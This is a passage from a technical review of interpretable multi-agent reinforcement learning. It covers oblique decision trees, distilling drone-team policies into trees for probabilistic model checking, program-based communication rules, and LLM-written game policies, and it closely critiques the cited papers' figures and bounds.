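A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of points, chooses the weights that put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. With two features, the boundary is a slanted line instead of a horizontal or vertical one. One slanted line can replace a series of ordinary tests that would approximate it in steps, which helps explain why RGMDT needs so few leaves.

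In the mazes, these tests are easy to follow because an agent's position has only two coordinates. Chen, Mei and colleagues describe part of a four-leaf tree for a single agent. If the agent's vertical coordinate is above 0.4652, it moves up if its horizontal coordinate is above 0.0125 and right if it is not.

With more features, the number of leaves becomes a poor guide to readability. Each agent in Milani and colleagues' Predator-prey has at least 22 features, so a four-leaf RGMDT tree would have three tests, each with at least 22 weights and a threshold, or at least 69 numbers in all. An ordinary tree of depth four has at most 15 tests, each with one feature and one threshold. Chen, Mei and colleagues cite Milani and colleagues for the view that trees of depth less than six are naturally interpretable, but Milani and colleagues' trees test one feature at a time.

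*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) shows both kinds of test for the cart-pole task. An ordinary tree first checks whether the pole's velocity is at most −0.800. A tree with weighted sums first computes −1.14s₀ − 0.30s₁ + 0.94s₂ + 0.11s₃ + 0.99 from four measurements, then turns the sum into a probability. RGMDT does not use probabilities in this way, but the sum alone is already hard to interpret. A person can still calculate it and predict the action, which keeps the tree simulatable in a narrow sense, but would find it much harder to say what the test is for.

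Researchers disagree about how much harder a tree is to interpret when its tests use weighted sums of features. *CART-ELC* (2025) describes such trees as still fairly interpretable, because they can be shallower. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) describes them as difficult to interpret on most datasets. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) says the tests become harder to read, especially when many features have non-zero weights.

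A weighted sum can also be easy to read if it corresponds to a measure people already use. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), the features are the proportions of a bridge's parts in each state of repair. A weighted sum of these closely resembles the health index that engineers already calculate, and the threshold works like a rule for when to repair.

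Where no such index exists, an algorithm can at least keep the sums short. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, copy single-agent policies into rules based on weighted sums and drop features that contribute little. They measure a policy's size by its number of parameters, so a long test counts for more than a short one, and the four-leaf tree with 69 numbers would no longer look small.

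## Drone teams: trees too large to read but small enough to verify

A tree that nobody can read may still be useful if a computer can check it. Bastani and colleagues tested this on Atari Pong by calculating how far the measurements of the ball and paddle can shift before the policy changes its action. The calculation took under 3 seconds per situation for VIPER's tree of 769 nodes, and 36 to 40 seconds for DAgger's tree of 7,967 nodes. For a neural network trained on the same game, a specialised tool took 12 seconds to 11 minutes in four situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Trees are easier to check because a program can go through the leaves one by one. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can trace the rules behind any single action but cannot work through such deep trees.

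Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, applied the idea to teams of drones that send each other messages. They copied each drone's network into a tree with about 1,800 tests, translated the trees into a mathematical model, and had a program calculate the probability of collisions and other events.

### The drones and their messages

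Three to seven simulated drones move on a 20-by-20 grid and have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets. Most results are for five drones. At each step, a drone stays still or moves one cell. It detects targets only within two cells, but its messages reach drones up to eight cells away. The team earns 10 points for each target and another 100 for capturing all three, and loses 1 point for each collision.

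Each message is one of 128 codes. The sender's network turns its observation into a list of numbers, compares this list with 128 reference lists learned in training, and sends the index of the closest one. Training, rather than a designer, gives the codes their meanings. In an earlier system with 16 codes, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) found that four codes mostly signalled the discovery of a target and another four mostly concerned obstacles (*Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*).

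### Fifty hand-designed features

A drone's raw observation consists of 14 numbers, including its position, velocity and number of neighbours. Trees built from these numbers alone matched the networks in only 78.2 per cent of situations. Farooq and Iqbal therefore designed 50 features and added them in three groups.

| Inputs to the tree (depth 15, five drones) | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Raw observations | 78.2% |
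| Plus 15 spatial features, such as distances to targets, neighbours and edges | 89.4% |
| Plus 20 communication features, such as the codes received | 94.7% |
| Plus 15 task features, such as targets captured and time left | 97.9% |

The spatial features help because one test on a distance replaces a series of tests on coordinates. The communication features add information, since the networks act on the messages they receive and the 14 raw numbers do not include those messages.

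Some features may also give the tree information that the drone lacks. The published formula for the distance to the nearest target covers all targets, but a drone detects only those within two cells. A tree that uses this formula is still useful for analysis, but it could not replace the drone's network unless the drone had extra sensors or messages.

Fidelity fell slightly as teams grew, from 98.2 per cent with three drones to 96.8 per cent with seven. Depth mattered more:

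| Depth (five drones) | Fidelity | Tests per drone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | not reported |
| 12 | 95.4% | not reported |
| 15 | 97.9% | about 1,800 |
| 20 | 98.3% | about 4,200 |

Increasing the depth from 15 to 20 more than doubles the tree's size but removes only about a fifth of the remaining disagreements. It also makes the process 71 per cent slower, so Farooq and Iqbal chose depth 15.

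These figures are for single drones. By the bounds on agreement derived for IVIPER, all five trees simultaneously match their networks in between 89.5 and 97.9 per cent of situations. Farooq and Iqbal fitted the trees to 100,000 examples of recorded play from 1,000 episodes, without DAgger's rounds of correction or VIPER's weights, so fidelity may be lower in situations that the trees' own mistakes create.

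### Why codes are easier to copy than continuous messages

Farooq and Iqbal repeated the process with two older systems, CommNet and TarMAC, whose messages are lists of 64 continuous numbers. CommNet averages the messages a drone receives, while TarMAC learns how much weight to give each one. The model checker can handle only a finite number of states, so Farooq and Iqbal sorted the messages into 128 clusters and used each message's cluster number as its code.

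| Messages | Task success of the networks | Fidelity of the trees | Properties met | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 learned codes | 73.8% | 97.9% | 16 of 18 | 52 minutes |
| TarMAC | 71.8% | 86.3% | 14 of 18 | 3 hours 12 minutes |
| CommNet | 70.2% | 84.7% | 13 of 18 | 2 hours 48 minutes |

The networks perform about equally well, but those that send codes are much easier to copy. This is probably because a tree tests one number at a time, and a learned code puts into a single value the meaning that a continuous message spreads over 64 numbers. Farooq and Iqbal say instead that continuous messages lose information at the boundaries between clusters. Their results suggest that this is not the main reason, since trees that received the continuous messages without clustering reached only 85.1 per cent.

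The number of codes made less difference. Fidelity was 95.8 per cent with 64 codes and 97.6 per cent with 256.

### Turning a tree into a model

PRISM is a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the probability of events in a precisely described system. Farooq and Iqbal describe the drones as a Markov chain, a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them. Each state contains the drones' positions, velocities and latest messages, the targets captured so far, and the time.

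All these quantities are whole numbers, so the translation has to turn the trees' thresholds into whole numbers too. For example, "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12", which is equivalent because squared distances on a grid are whole numbers and 3.5² is 12.25.

The model has two sources of randomness, the drones' starting positions and their occasional departures from their trees. A drone follows its tree with probability equal to the purity of the leaf it reaches, which is the share of test examples at that leaf in which the network took the leaf's action. If a leaf for "up" has a purity of 0.94, the drone moves up with probability 0.94 and otherwise takes one of the other actions at random.

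This is meant to imitate the disagreements between tree and network, but the network does not depart from the tree at random. Suppose it does so only when another drone is on its left. If it then always moves right, the model will overstate the danger, and if it always moves left, the model will understate it. The purities are also rough estimates, since 20,000 test examples spread over 1,801 leaves average only 11 per leaf. But they made little difference to the results. Setting every purity to 1 lowered the calculated collision probability from 0.3 to 0.25 per cent.

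PRISM can compute the probability of an event or, as PRISM's *The P operator* explains, check whether that probability meets a given bound. If a model has several starting states, PRISM counts a bound as met only when it holds from all of them. Farooq and Iqbal instead average over random starts, which is a weaker requirement. If 1 per cent of starting formations had a 20 per cent collision risk and the rest had a 0.1 per cent risk, the average would still be about 0.3 per cent.

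### Checking the drones in pairs

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of drones, so a model of the whole team soon becomes too large. Every collision involves two drones, however, and the probability that any collision occurs is at most the sum of the probabilities for all the pairs:

P(any collision) ≤ sum over all pairs of P(the pair collides).

Five drones form 10 pairs, and seven form 21. If each pair in a five-drone team had a collision probability of 0.03 per cent, the probability of any collision in the team would be at most 0.3 per cent, even if collisions between different pairs were not independent.

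A pair of drones is difficult to analyse in isolation because both also react to drones outside the pair. Farooq and Iqbal replace the outside drones with a statistical model of how drones behaved in 1,000 recorded episodes. The model gives the probability of each movement based on the drone's region of the grid, its number of neighbours and its distance from them. They count 48 combinations of these conditions, but the categories they list (4 × 4 regions, four levels of neighbours and three distance ranges) would give 192.

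The inequality guarantees an upper limit on the team's collision probability only if the pairwise probabilities are correct, and here they depend on this rough model. The available checks are encouraging. For three drones, PRISM could analyse the whole team at once and found a collision probability of 0.10 per cent, compared with 0.12 per cent from the sum over pairs. For seven drones, simulation gave 0.38 per cent, compared with 0.41 per cent from the sum.

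The whole process took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven.

### The added error exceeds the 1 per cent limit

Farooq and Iqbal also estimate how much the statistical model could distort the result for seven drones. They assume an error of up to 0.08 percentage points for each pair, or 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points in total. Adding this to the calculated 0.41 per cent gives 2.09 per cent, which is above the safety limit of 1 per cent, although they write that the total would be well below it. Even for five drones, the total would be 0.3 + 10 × 0.08 = 1.1 per cent.

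The 0.08 may have been misapplied. It comes from a test that used only half of the recorded episodes, and it is the change in the collision figure for the whole team, not for one pair. If so, there is no reason to multiply it by 21, the number of pairs, and the total for seven drones would be 0.41 + 0.08 = 0.49 per cent. That is below the 1 per cent limit, but one test with less data does not establish the largest possible error. To guarantee that the total stays below the limit, the error per pair would have to be below 0.59 / 21, or about 0.028 percentage points.

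Larger teams have a related problem. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and at 0.03 per cent per pair the sum is 1.35 per cent. The team might still be safe, but the method could no longer show that it is.

Farooq and Iqbal propose the better approach of giving PRISM a range for each uncertain probability instead of a single estimate. They expect this to raise the collision figure from 0.3 to about 0.8 per cent. The new figure would account for uncertainty about the neighbours, but not for the differences between the trees and the networks.

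### Eighteen properties

Farooq and Iqbal tested 18 properties: five about safety, six about making progress and seven about cooperation. The table shows nine of them for five drones. They also checked six of the 18 in 10,000 simulated episodes with the original networks, and the last column gives those results.

| Property | Requirement | Tree model | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
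| Crossing the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Minimum separation always kept | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Deadlock | at most 2% | 0.8% | not compared |
| Team always connected by messages | at least 90% | 94.3% | not compared |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured in 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% (not met) | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
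| Drones take different roles | at least 75% | 68.8% (not met) | not compared |

They report that the trees met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five for safety. That count seems too high by at least one. One requirement is a probability of at least 70 per cent that the team captures three or more targets, and they count it as met. But there are only three targets and every episode ends by step 200, so this is the same event as capturing all the targets within 200 steps, which has a probability of 43.8 per cent. The networks' task success rate of 73.8 per cent is also hard to reconcile with their 48.2 per cent for capturing all the targets.

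Two of the safety figures do not fit the paper's description of random starting positions. If five drones start in different cells chosen at random, any given drone is out of message range of all the others in at least 19 per cent of starts, so the team could not have been connected throughout the reported 94.3 per cent of episodes. In about 17 per cent of starts, two drones would be in neighbouring cells, closer than the paper's example separation of two cells. The starts may have been less random than described, or the figures may ignore the first steps. It is therefore unclear which starting positions the safety results cover.

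### How well the results carry over to the networks

Farooq and Iqbal compared the trees and the networks on three safety properties and found differences of at most 0.6 percentage points. They say these differences lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but in all six comparisons the difference exceeds the stated margin. For collisions, for example, the difference is 0.1 points and the margin is 0.09. The differences are therefore probably real, though small. The tree model did worse than the networks in every case, so it understates their safety.

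The loss is larger where the drones have to work together. The probability of a coordinated capture is 3.7 points lower for the tree model, and the probability of capturing all the targets is 4.4 points lower (43.8% against 48.2%). The ratio of those two percentages, about 0.91, only approximates a joint performance ratio, because the model partly replaces the other drones with recorded behaviour instead of having all five trees act together.

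Farooq and Iqbal attribute the pattern to where the trees and networks disagree. They found that 68 per cent of the disagreements occurred in crowded regions, where a drone has at least three neighbours within message range. Only 7 per cent occurred within two cells of another drone, where a wrong move could quickly cause a collision. The trees disagree with the networks in 2.1 per cent of all situations, so disagreements this close to another drone occur in about 0.15 per cent of situations.

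The explanation is plausible, but testing it requires the rate of disagreement in each kind of situation. If drones spend 68 per cent of their time in crowded regions, the trees are no less accurate there than elsewhere. Similarly, there may be few disagreements close to other drones simply because drones rarely get that close.

### Why the worst-case bound is useless here

Farooq and Iqbal also give a mathematical bound that connects the two kinds of policy:

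p_network ≤ p_tree + H × ε.

Here p is the probability of a bad event such as a collision, H is the number of steps and ε is the share of situations in which the tree and the network disagree. If both start from the same position, they act identically until they first disagree, so only an episode with a disagreement can end in a collision for one and not the other. The probability of at least one disagreement in H steps is at most H × ε, which gives the bound.

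With 200 steps and 2.1 per cent disagreement, H × ε is 4.2. The upper bound on the collision probability is therefore about 420 per cent, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100 per cent. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge this and rely on simulation instead.

The correct figure for a team is even larger, because ε is the rate for one drone and a disagreement by any of the five can change the episode. The added term can then be as large as 5 × 200 × 0.021 = 21, which is the average number of disagreements in an episode that lasts all 200 steps. The bound allows for any one of them to cause a collision, but in practice almost all are harmless.

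The trees have a collision probability of 0.3 per cent, so guaranteeing a collision probability below 1 per cent would require H × ε to be below 0.7 per cent. Even for a single drone, that allows only one disagreement in about 28,600 decisions, whereas the actual rate is about one in 48.

This bound grows linearly with episode length, while Ross and colleagues' bound for copies of recorded play grows quadratically. The difference arises because this bound concerns whether a collision happens, not how much reward is lost afterwards.

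Collecting better data would not produce a much better guarantee that holds for all tasks. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, even methods that can query the expert, such as DAgger, do no better than copying recorded play. A useful bound would have to use facts about the specific task. For example, if we could show that disagreements far from any other drone are harmless, the bound would only have to count the few that occur near other drones. Farooq and Iqbal suggest developing bounds of this kind.

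### What has been proved

PRISM calculated probabilities for a model in which trees control the drones, with random departures at the leaves and a statistical model of the neighbours. The calculations cover everything that can happen in that model, including events too rare to appear in a simulation. They prove nothing about the neural networks and fall slightly short of a proof about a team of trees. The result for three drones comes closest to such a proof, because PRISM checked the whole team together.

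The evidence that the networks are safe comes from the simulation, which would have shown a collision rate of about 0.2 per cent without any trees. The tree model is more useful for questions that would otherwise need many new simulations. Farooq and Iqbal note that a user can change the starting positions in the model and rerun the check without building new trees. But the trees learned from the original positions, so they might imitate the networks less accurately from new ones.

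Checking the networks directly would avoid the errors of distillation. Farooq and Iqbal describe the existing tools for this as limited to single agents, but Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, had already extended one of them to several agents. The tool queries the networks for an action in every state they can reach and builds the Markov chain from those actions. In a game with three agents on a 4 by 4 grid, it took 47 seconds to compute a collision probability of 36 per cent. But the agents take turns and observe the whole state, which makes the problem much easier than it is for the drones. In a larger game, the check had not finished after 24 hours.

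*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking each agent's network separately, including networks with memory. The team passes if every agent meets its own requirements. This avoids the exponential growth in states, but someone first has to turn a shared requirement such as "no collisions" into a rule for each drone. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) still lists teams among open challenges.

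### What people read instead

With 1,800 tests per drone, the trees are too large to read in full, so Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors follow the paths to leaves where collisions are likely and extract subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes, less than 1 per cent of each tree. They also count how often the trees test each feature. The most common are the distance to the nearest target (18 per cent of tests), the number of drones in message range (12 per cent) and the distance to the boundary (9 per cent).

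A small subtree is only part of an explanation. A path in a tree of depth 15 can contain 15 tests, so a small subtree may show little more than one complete path. If the subtree starts below the root, the reader also needs the tests that lead to it. A drone can also choose a bad route several steps before it gets close to another drone, so an auditor who reads only the leaves used just before a collision could miss the decision that caused it.

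Another option is to shrink the whole tree once it is built. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removed 90 per cent of a tree for a problem with 1.5 million states while losing only 1 per cent of the best possible performance. The method is designed for a single decision-maker and needs an exact model of the environment, which the drone grid could provide. But even a 90 per cent cut would leave each drone with about 180 tests, twelve times as many as a tree of depth four can hold.

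## Programs and rules extracted from trained teams

The drone trees matched their networks much better once Farooq and Iqbal added features such as the distance to the nearest target. Each of these features is calculated from a set of objects, and someone had to design it before the tree could test it. A program can include such calculations itself.

A program can find "the nearest agent in my direction of travel" in one line, however many teammates there are. It drops the teammates that are not ahead, scores each of the others by minus its distance, and picks the highest score. The trees of Milani and colleagues use one-feature tests, which cannot directly compare the distances of two teammates. Even with tests that could, a tree would need at least eight comparisons on every path to find the nearest of nine teammates, and therefore at least 2⁸ = 256 leaves.

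### Learning whom to listen to

In *Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication*, Inala, Yang and colleagues (2021), a group that includes all three developers of VIPER, used programs of this kind to decide which teammates each agent should listen to. The agents can see roughly where the others are, but they have to ask for anything else, such as another agent's goal. Because bandwidth is limited, the aim is to do the task well while keeping the busiest agent's message count low.

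All the agents share one policy, which Inala and colleagues build in three steps:

1. Train a team of transformers, networks that decide how much attention to pay to each of their inputs. Every agent receives a message, a list of numbers, from every other agent and gives each message a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the agent chooses its action from its own state and the weighted sum of the messages.
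2. Search for a program that picks a few senders for each agent. All other messages get a weight of zero, and the remaining weights grow in proportion until they add up to 1 again. If four messages had weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 and the program keeps the first two, their new weights are about 0.71 and 0.29.
3. Retrain the network with the program in place. This takes 1,000 rollouts, compared with 10,000 for the original training.

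### The rules and the search

A program consists of two to five rules, each of which picks one sender. A rule has one of two forms:

argmax(map(F, filter(B, ℓ))) or random(filter(B, ℓ)).

Here ℓ is the list of agents, and *filter* keeps those that meet condition B. In the first form, *map* gives each remaining agent a score F and *argmax* picks the agent with the highest score. The second form picks one of the remaining agents at random.

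The score F is a weighted sum of features, such as the other agent's distance and direction. The condition B requires a weighted sum to be at least zero, or joins several such requirements with "and" or "or". Optional features multiply the agent's own coordinates and those of its goal by the other agent's relative coordinates. A weighted sum of these products can test whether the other agent is in the direction of the goal, so a rule can express "in my direction of travel". However, a condition with many weights is as hard to interpret as the tests in RGMDT's trees.

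The search looks for the program P with the highest value of

−E[ Σ ‖a_t − a_t^P‖₁ ] − λ E[ Σ max_i deg_i,t ].

Both sums run over the steps of an episode, and E is the average over episodes. The first term compares a_t, the actions of the original transformers, with a_t^P, the actions the same networks output when they receive messages only from the senders that P selects. The second term counts the messages that the busiest agent sends and receives at each step, and λ sets the weight of this count. If one program changes the actions by 2 per step and gives the busiest agent 9 messages, while another changes them by 3 and gives it 5, then with λ at 0.5 the first scores −6.5 per step and the second −5.5, so the second is better.

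The search therefore compares actions rather than attention weights. If an agent's message made no difference to the action, a program can leave that agent out without penalty, even if the transformer attended to it.

Ordinary neural training cannot optimise this objective because the busiest agent's load changes in whole messages and provides no gradient. Inala and colleagues instead used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random search that repeatedly makes a small change to the current program, such as a new threshold. It usually moves to the new program if the score improves, and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. They ran 10,000 steps for each program.

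All the candidate programs are scored on the same 300 recorded episodes of the original transformers, because new rollouts for each one would have been too slow. Inala and colleagues acknowledge the risk of drift, and copying recorded play failed badly for the trees in the traffic corridors. Drift is probably less harmful with these programs because a network still chooses the actions, and retraining exposes it to the situations that the program leads to.

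### A two-rule program in plain words

In one example, two groups of agents start on opposite sides of a space and have to swap places without colliding. The search found this program:

- argmax(map(−d, filter(θ ≥ −1.85, ℓ)))
- random(filter(d ≥ 3.41, ℓ))

Here d is the distance to the other agent and θ is its direction in radians. An agent listens to the nearest agent that is not to its lower left, and to one random agent at least 3.41 units away. The first rule helps it avoid its neighbours. Inala and colleagues describe the second as picking a random agent from the other group, with which the agent has to coordinate its route. That is true while the groups are far apart, but once they meet, some members of the other group will be closer than 3.41 units and the rule will skip them.

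The purpose of the direction test is less clear, since it excludes only about a fifth of all directions. *In Transformer We Trust* (Baran et al., 2026) gives listening to the nearest neighbour in the direction of travel as an example of the rules this method produces. The first rule does not do this, because the two groups share the program but travel in opposite directions, and a fixed range of directions cannot mean "ahead" for both. A program for another task comes closer to the example. One of its rules picks a random agent in the direction of the goal, and another favours nearby agents.

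### Why random choice spreads the load

Suppose ten agents in one group each need to hear from any one of ten agents in another. If the rule is "listen to the nearest" and the first group is close together, all ten may pick the same agent, which then must send ten messages. If each picks at random, an agent in the second group gets one request and the busiest gets about 2.7, on average. A central planner could do slightly better by assigning each agent a different partner, but the agents would first have to communicate with the planner.

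Inala and colleagues tested this by removing the random form from the language. In the two tasks with groups, the teams performed about as well as before, but the busiest agent had to send more messages. Inala and colleagues suggest that a fixed rule can hardly distinguish between the members of a group, so all the agents ask the same few members.

Randomness has a cost for the reader, who can work out which agents a rule might pick but not which one it will pick.

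### Three tasks

Inala and colleagues tested the method in three tasks, with 20 random seeds each:

- **Random-cross:** up to four groups cross a space from different sides. Each group is present with a probability of 0.33, so agents have to find out whether anyone is in their way.
- **Random-grid:** three groups move between neighbouring areas of a 3 by 3 grid, so whom an agent needs to hear from depends on its goal.
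- **Unlabelled goals:** there are as many goals as agents, and nobody has an assigned goal. The agents have to divide the goals among themselves, using two rounds of messages per step.

In random-cross and random-grid, the retrained teams did about as well as transformers in which each agent received messages from all the others, and their busiest agent had a lower load than the busiest agent under any other method. Teams in which each agent received messages only from its nearest neighbours did worse. In random-cross, their agents could not find out whether other groups were present, so they took the longer route even when the space was empty.

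Another simple alternative keeps only the messages with the highest attention weights. This limits how many messages an agent receives but not how many it sends, and many agents ended up receiving messages from the same few senders.

The programs did not perform well without retraining, presumably because the network had learned to act on a blend of every agent's messages and now received only a few.

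The result on unlabelled goals was weaker. The program did slightly worse than the full transformers and about as well as having agents listen to their nearest neighbours, although it kept the maximum load lower. It still did much better than no communication, which gave a loss of 4.13. The loss measures how far the agents are from each committing fully to a different goal, so 4.13 is roughly equivalent to four goals that no agent is heading for.

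When each link in random-grid had a 50 per cent chance of failing, the best program used four rules instead of two and performed about as well as the transformers. If the rules pick different agents and the links fail independently, the chance that an agent hears from no others falls from 25 per cent with two rules to about 6 per cent with four.

Inala and colleagues also replaced the program with a decision tree, which gave the busiest agent a high load in all three tasks. They conclude that operations on lists are necessary. The comparison is not quite fair, because they trained the tree to copy a central solution for who should listen to whom. A tree with only one agent's information may be unable to reproduce that solution, and its training, unlike the program search, did not penalise high loads directly.

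Inala and colleagues also tried learning the choice of senders by reinforcement learning alone, without the neural teacher. Each of the ten agents then had 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of senders to choose from at every step. The teams either performed badly or communicated a great deal.

In the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published with *Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication*, one reviewer pointed out that the error bars often overlap, and another noted that all the experiments concern navigation. A third called the rules ad hoc and the word "program" misleading for two such simple rules. The designer does fix the two forms a rule can take, but the search finds the conditions and scores.

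### The actions stay neural

The program determines only which agents each agent listens to. One network still generates the messages, and another converts them into movements. The two rules show where an agent's information comes from, but a reader cannot use them to predict where the agent will go, so the policy as a whole is not simulatable.

The rules do show that, with one round of messages per step, a message from an agent the program did not pick cannot have influenced the action. But when there are two rounds, as in unlabelled goals, information from an unpicked agent can still arrive through a third agent.

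Keeping the network also avoids a common problem in program search by imitation. A representation gap exists when the language contains no program that acts like the expert, and *InnateCoder* (2025) warns that the expert may then steer the search towards poor programs. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes how two single-agent methods handle imitation. NDPS first looks for programs that agree with the expert's actions, then picks the one with the highest return and improves it on a mixture of agreement and return. PROPEL trains the expert to always stay close to what a program can express. Inala and colleagues leave the hard part to the network and let it adapt to the program afterwards.

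### MARLeME: ranking arguments written by hand

In *MARLeME* (Kazhdan, Shams and Liò, 2020), symbolic rules determine the agents' actions, but people have to write the rules. The user supplies a list of arguments of the form "if this condition holds, this agent should do that" and defines when two of them conflict. The algorithm learns only which arguments take priority in a conflict.

For every recorded situation, the algorithm lists the arguments that apply. Each argument for the action the agent took scores a point against every applicable argument for a different action. The algorithm drops pairs of arguments with few points and ranks the winner above the loser in each remaining pair. Where recorded play does not determine the order, the algorithm uses a default ranking from the user.

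Kazhdan and colleagues tested this on RoboCup Takeaway, a simulated football game in which three learning takers try to win the ball from four keepers with fixed programs. The takers learned with an older method that does not use neural networks. The list contains 17 arguments for each taker. One is for tackling the ball if the taker is closest to the keeper who has it, and the others are for marking a particular keeper, for example because that keeper is far from all the takers.

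Two arguments conflict if they recommend different actions to the same taker or the same action to different takers. The second condition divides the work among the takers. If one argument recommends that taker 1 mark a keeper and another recommends that taker 2 mark the same keeper, only the higher-ranked argument can be accepted.

The fidelities were 0.86, 0.68 and 0.84. If all three figures come from the same situations, the earlier bounds imply that the whole team matched the originals in only 38 to 68 per cent of them. Yet the team ended episodes in 10.71 seconds on average, compared with 9.55 for the original takers. That is a joint performance ratio of about 0.89, so many of the disagreements must have done little harm.

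The rankings also suggest what role each taker plays. All three put tackling first. After that, taker 2 focuses on keeper 3 and taker 3 on keeper 4, while taker 1 marks keeper 2 or 3, depending on which is closer. The description of taker 2 is the least reliable because its model chooses a different action from the original policy in about a third of situations.

A policy built from arguments can still be long. For Mountain Car, a single-agent task in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, Kazhdan and colleagues automatically generated 1,200 arguments by dividing position and speed into 20 ranges each. The resulting policy had a fidelity of 0.93, but it is essentially a large lookup table.

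### Readable rules that miss most of the behaviour

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, automate more of the work. The user supplies only a vocabulary, with terms such as "a requested shelf is in this direction at this distance", and a solver called ILASP searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the agents' recorded behavior. They applied the method to two neural agents controlling warehouse robots that deliver shelves together.

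The rules are short, and some make obvious sense. For example, a robot carrying nothing goes forward if a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. Others are puzzling, such as the rule that a robot carrying an unwanted shelf goes forward if it can see another robot anywhere to the west. Even simple rules are easy to misread. Veronese and colleagues explain one rule as picking up a shelf from one cell below it, but the printed rule requires requested shelves at distance zero to the south and east.

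By the end of training, the rules matched almost 30 per cent of the robots' actions. The robots have four actions, so random guessing would match 25 per cent. The measure is also generous, because it counts a match even if the rules recommend other actions as well. For most of the robots' actions, therefore, the rules gave the wrong action or none. The rules for loading and unloading shelves fit much better than those for movement, and still fit well in larger warehouses.

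### Formulae that agents pass on

In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (November 2026), Wang, Bulitko and colleagues used a transformer in a different role, to write the symbolic policies. Their agents eat grass, reproduce with random mutations and die in an artificial-life simulation. The agents' networks come from evolution rather than reinforcement learning. Each network has 300 weights and turns 11 inputs, such as the amount of grass and the presence of other agents in each direction, into a move or a decision to stay put.

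Wang and colleagues distil an agent's network into a formula of at most 30 tokens, where a token is one input, constant or operator. They generated 450,100 random formulae and recorded each one's outputs on random inputs. They then trained a transformer to infer the formula from 64 examples of inputs and actions. To distil an agent, they run its network on random inputs and give the transformer those inputs and the resulting actions.

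They tested this on 243 agents. With its faster setting, the transformer took an average of 0.63 seconds per agent, and with a more thorough one 4.08 seconds. At both settings, its average fidelity was higher than that of a genetic algorithm, which evolves a population of candidate formulae, even when the genetic algorithm had 45 minutes. They plot these averages without stating them, but they do give details for one agent from a preliminary experiment. Its formula has five tokens:

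argmax(grass to the left, grass above, grass to the right, age).

The agent goes left, up or right, whichever direction has the most grass. If its age (on a scale from 0 to 1) exceeds all three grass amounts, it goes down instead. The formula matched the network on 509 of 512 test inputs, a fidelity of about 99 per cent.

However, these inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, not situations from the agent's life, so the test showed an agent with others close by on every side as often as one in open space. Fidelity in the situations an agent meets could be higher or lower. The 243 agents were also a favourable selection from 5.6 million. Wang and colleagues kept only those that lived long enough, varied their actions and usually made the move that gained the most energy, and a short formula about grass probably suits such agents best.

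The formulae also let agents teach each other. Every 25 steps, an agent with enough energy distils its network into a formula and retrains on examples generated from it. The agent then sends the formula to a random agent, which trains on it in the same way. A formula is much shorter than a list of weights, and agents with different network architectures could also use it.

In a small world, this made agents live longer and the population die out later. But the language in that experiment contained only one formula, "go where there is most grass", so agents could teach only this rule, whatever they had learned. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of giving every agent a good rule chosen by the designers, not of sharing what agents have discovered. In a larger world with the full language, the effect disappeared. Distillation also used none of the agents' energy. The transformer has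 5.4 million weights, and Wang and colleagues note that if running it used energy at the usual rate, an agent would die after a single use.

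## Readable policies made without a neural teacher

Most of the methods so far copy a trained team. People who have no network to explain can train a readable policy directly. Recent work does this mainly with large language models, which write policies as code. An older approach trains decision trees with the same gradient methods used to train neural networks.

### Code written to beat other code

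Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, adapt a procedure for two-player games called Policy-Space Response Oracles, or PSRO. PSRO keeps a growing list of policies and repeatedly adds one that does well against those already on it. Normally the new policy is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. In the adapted version, CSRO, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) writes it as a Python program. Each of the 20 rounds has five steps:

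1. Play the policies on the list against each other and record the payoffs.
2. Calculate the equilibrium mixture, a set of probabilities for using these policies that none of them can beat on average.
3. Give the language model the rules of the game, the required code format, and either the code of the opponents in the mixture or a summary of how they play.
4. Test the new program against the mixture and, in some versions, have the model revise it.
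5. Add the program to the list.

Suppose the game is a single throw of rock-paper-scissors and the list contains only "always rock". The best response is "always paper", which joins the list. The mixture then consists entirely of paper, so the next response is "always scissors". With all three on the list, the mixture uses each a third of the time, and no new program can beat it on average.

Hennes and colleagues compare three versions of the fourth step. The first makes no revisions. The second, linear refinement, makes up to ten revisions, stopping once the program is no longer losing. The third uses AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to repeatedly change many programs in parallel, favouring those that score well.

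### Rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs

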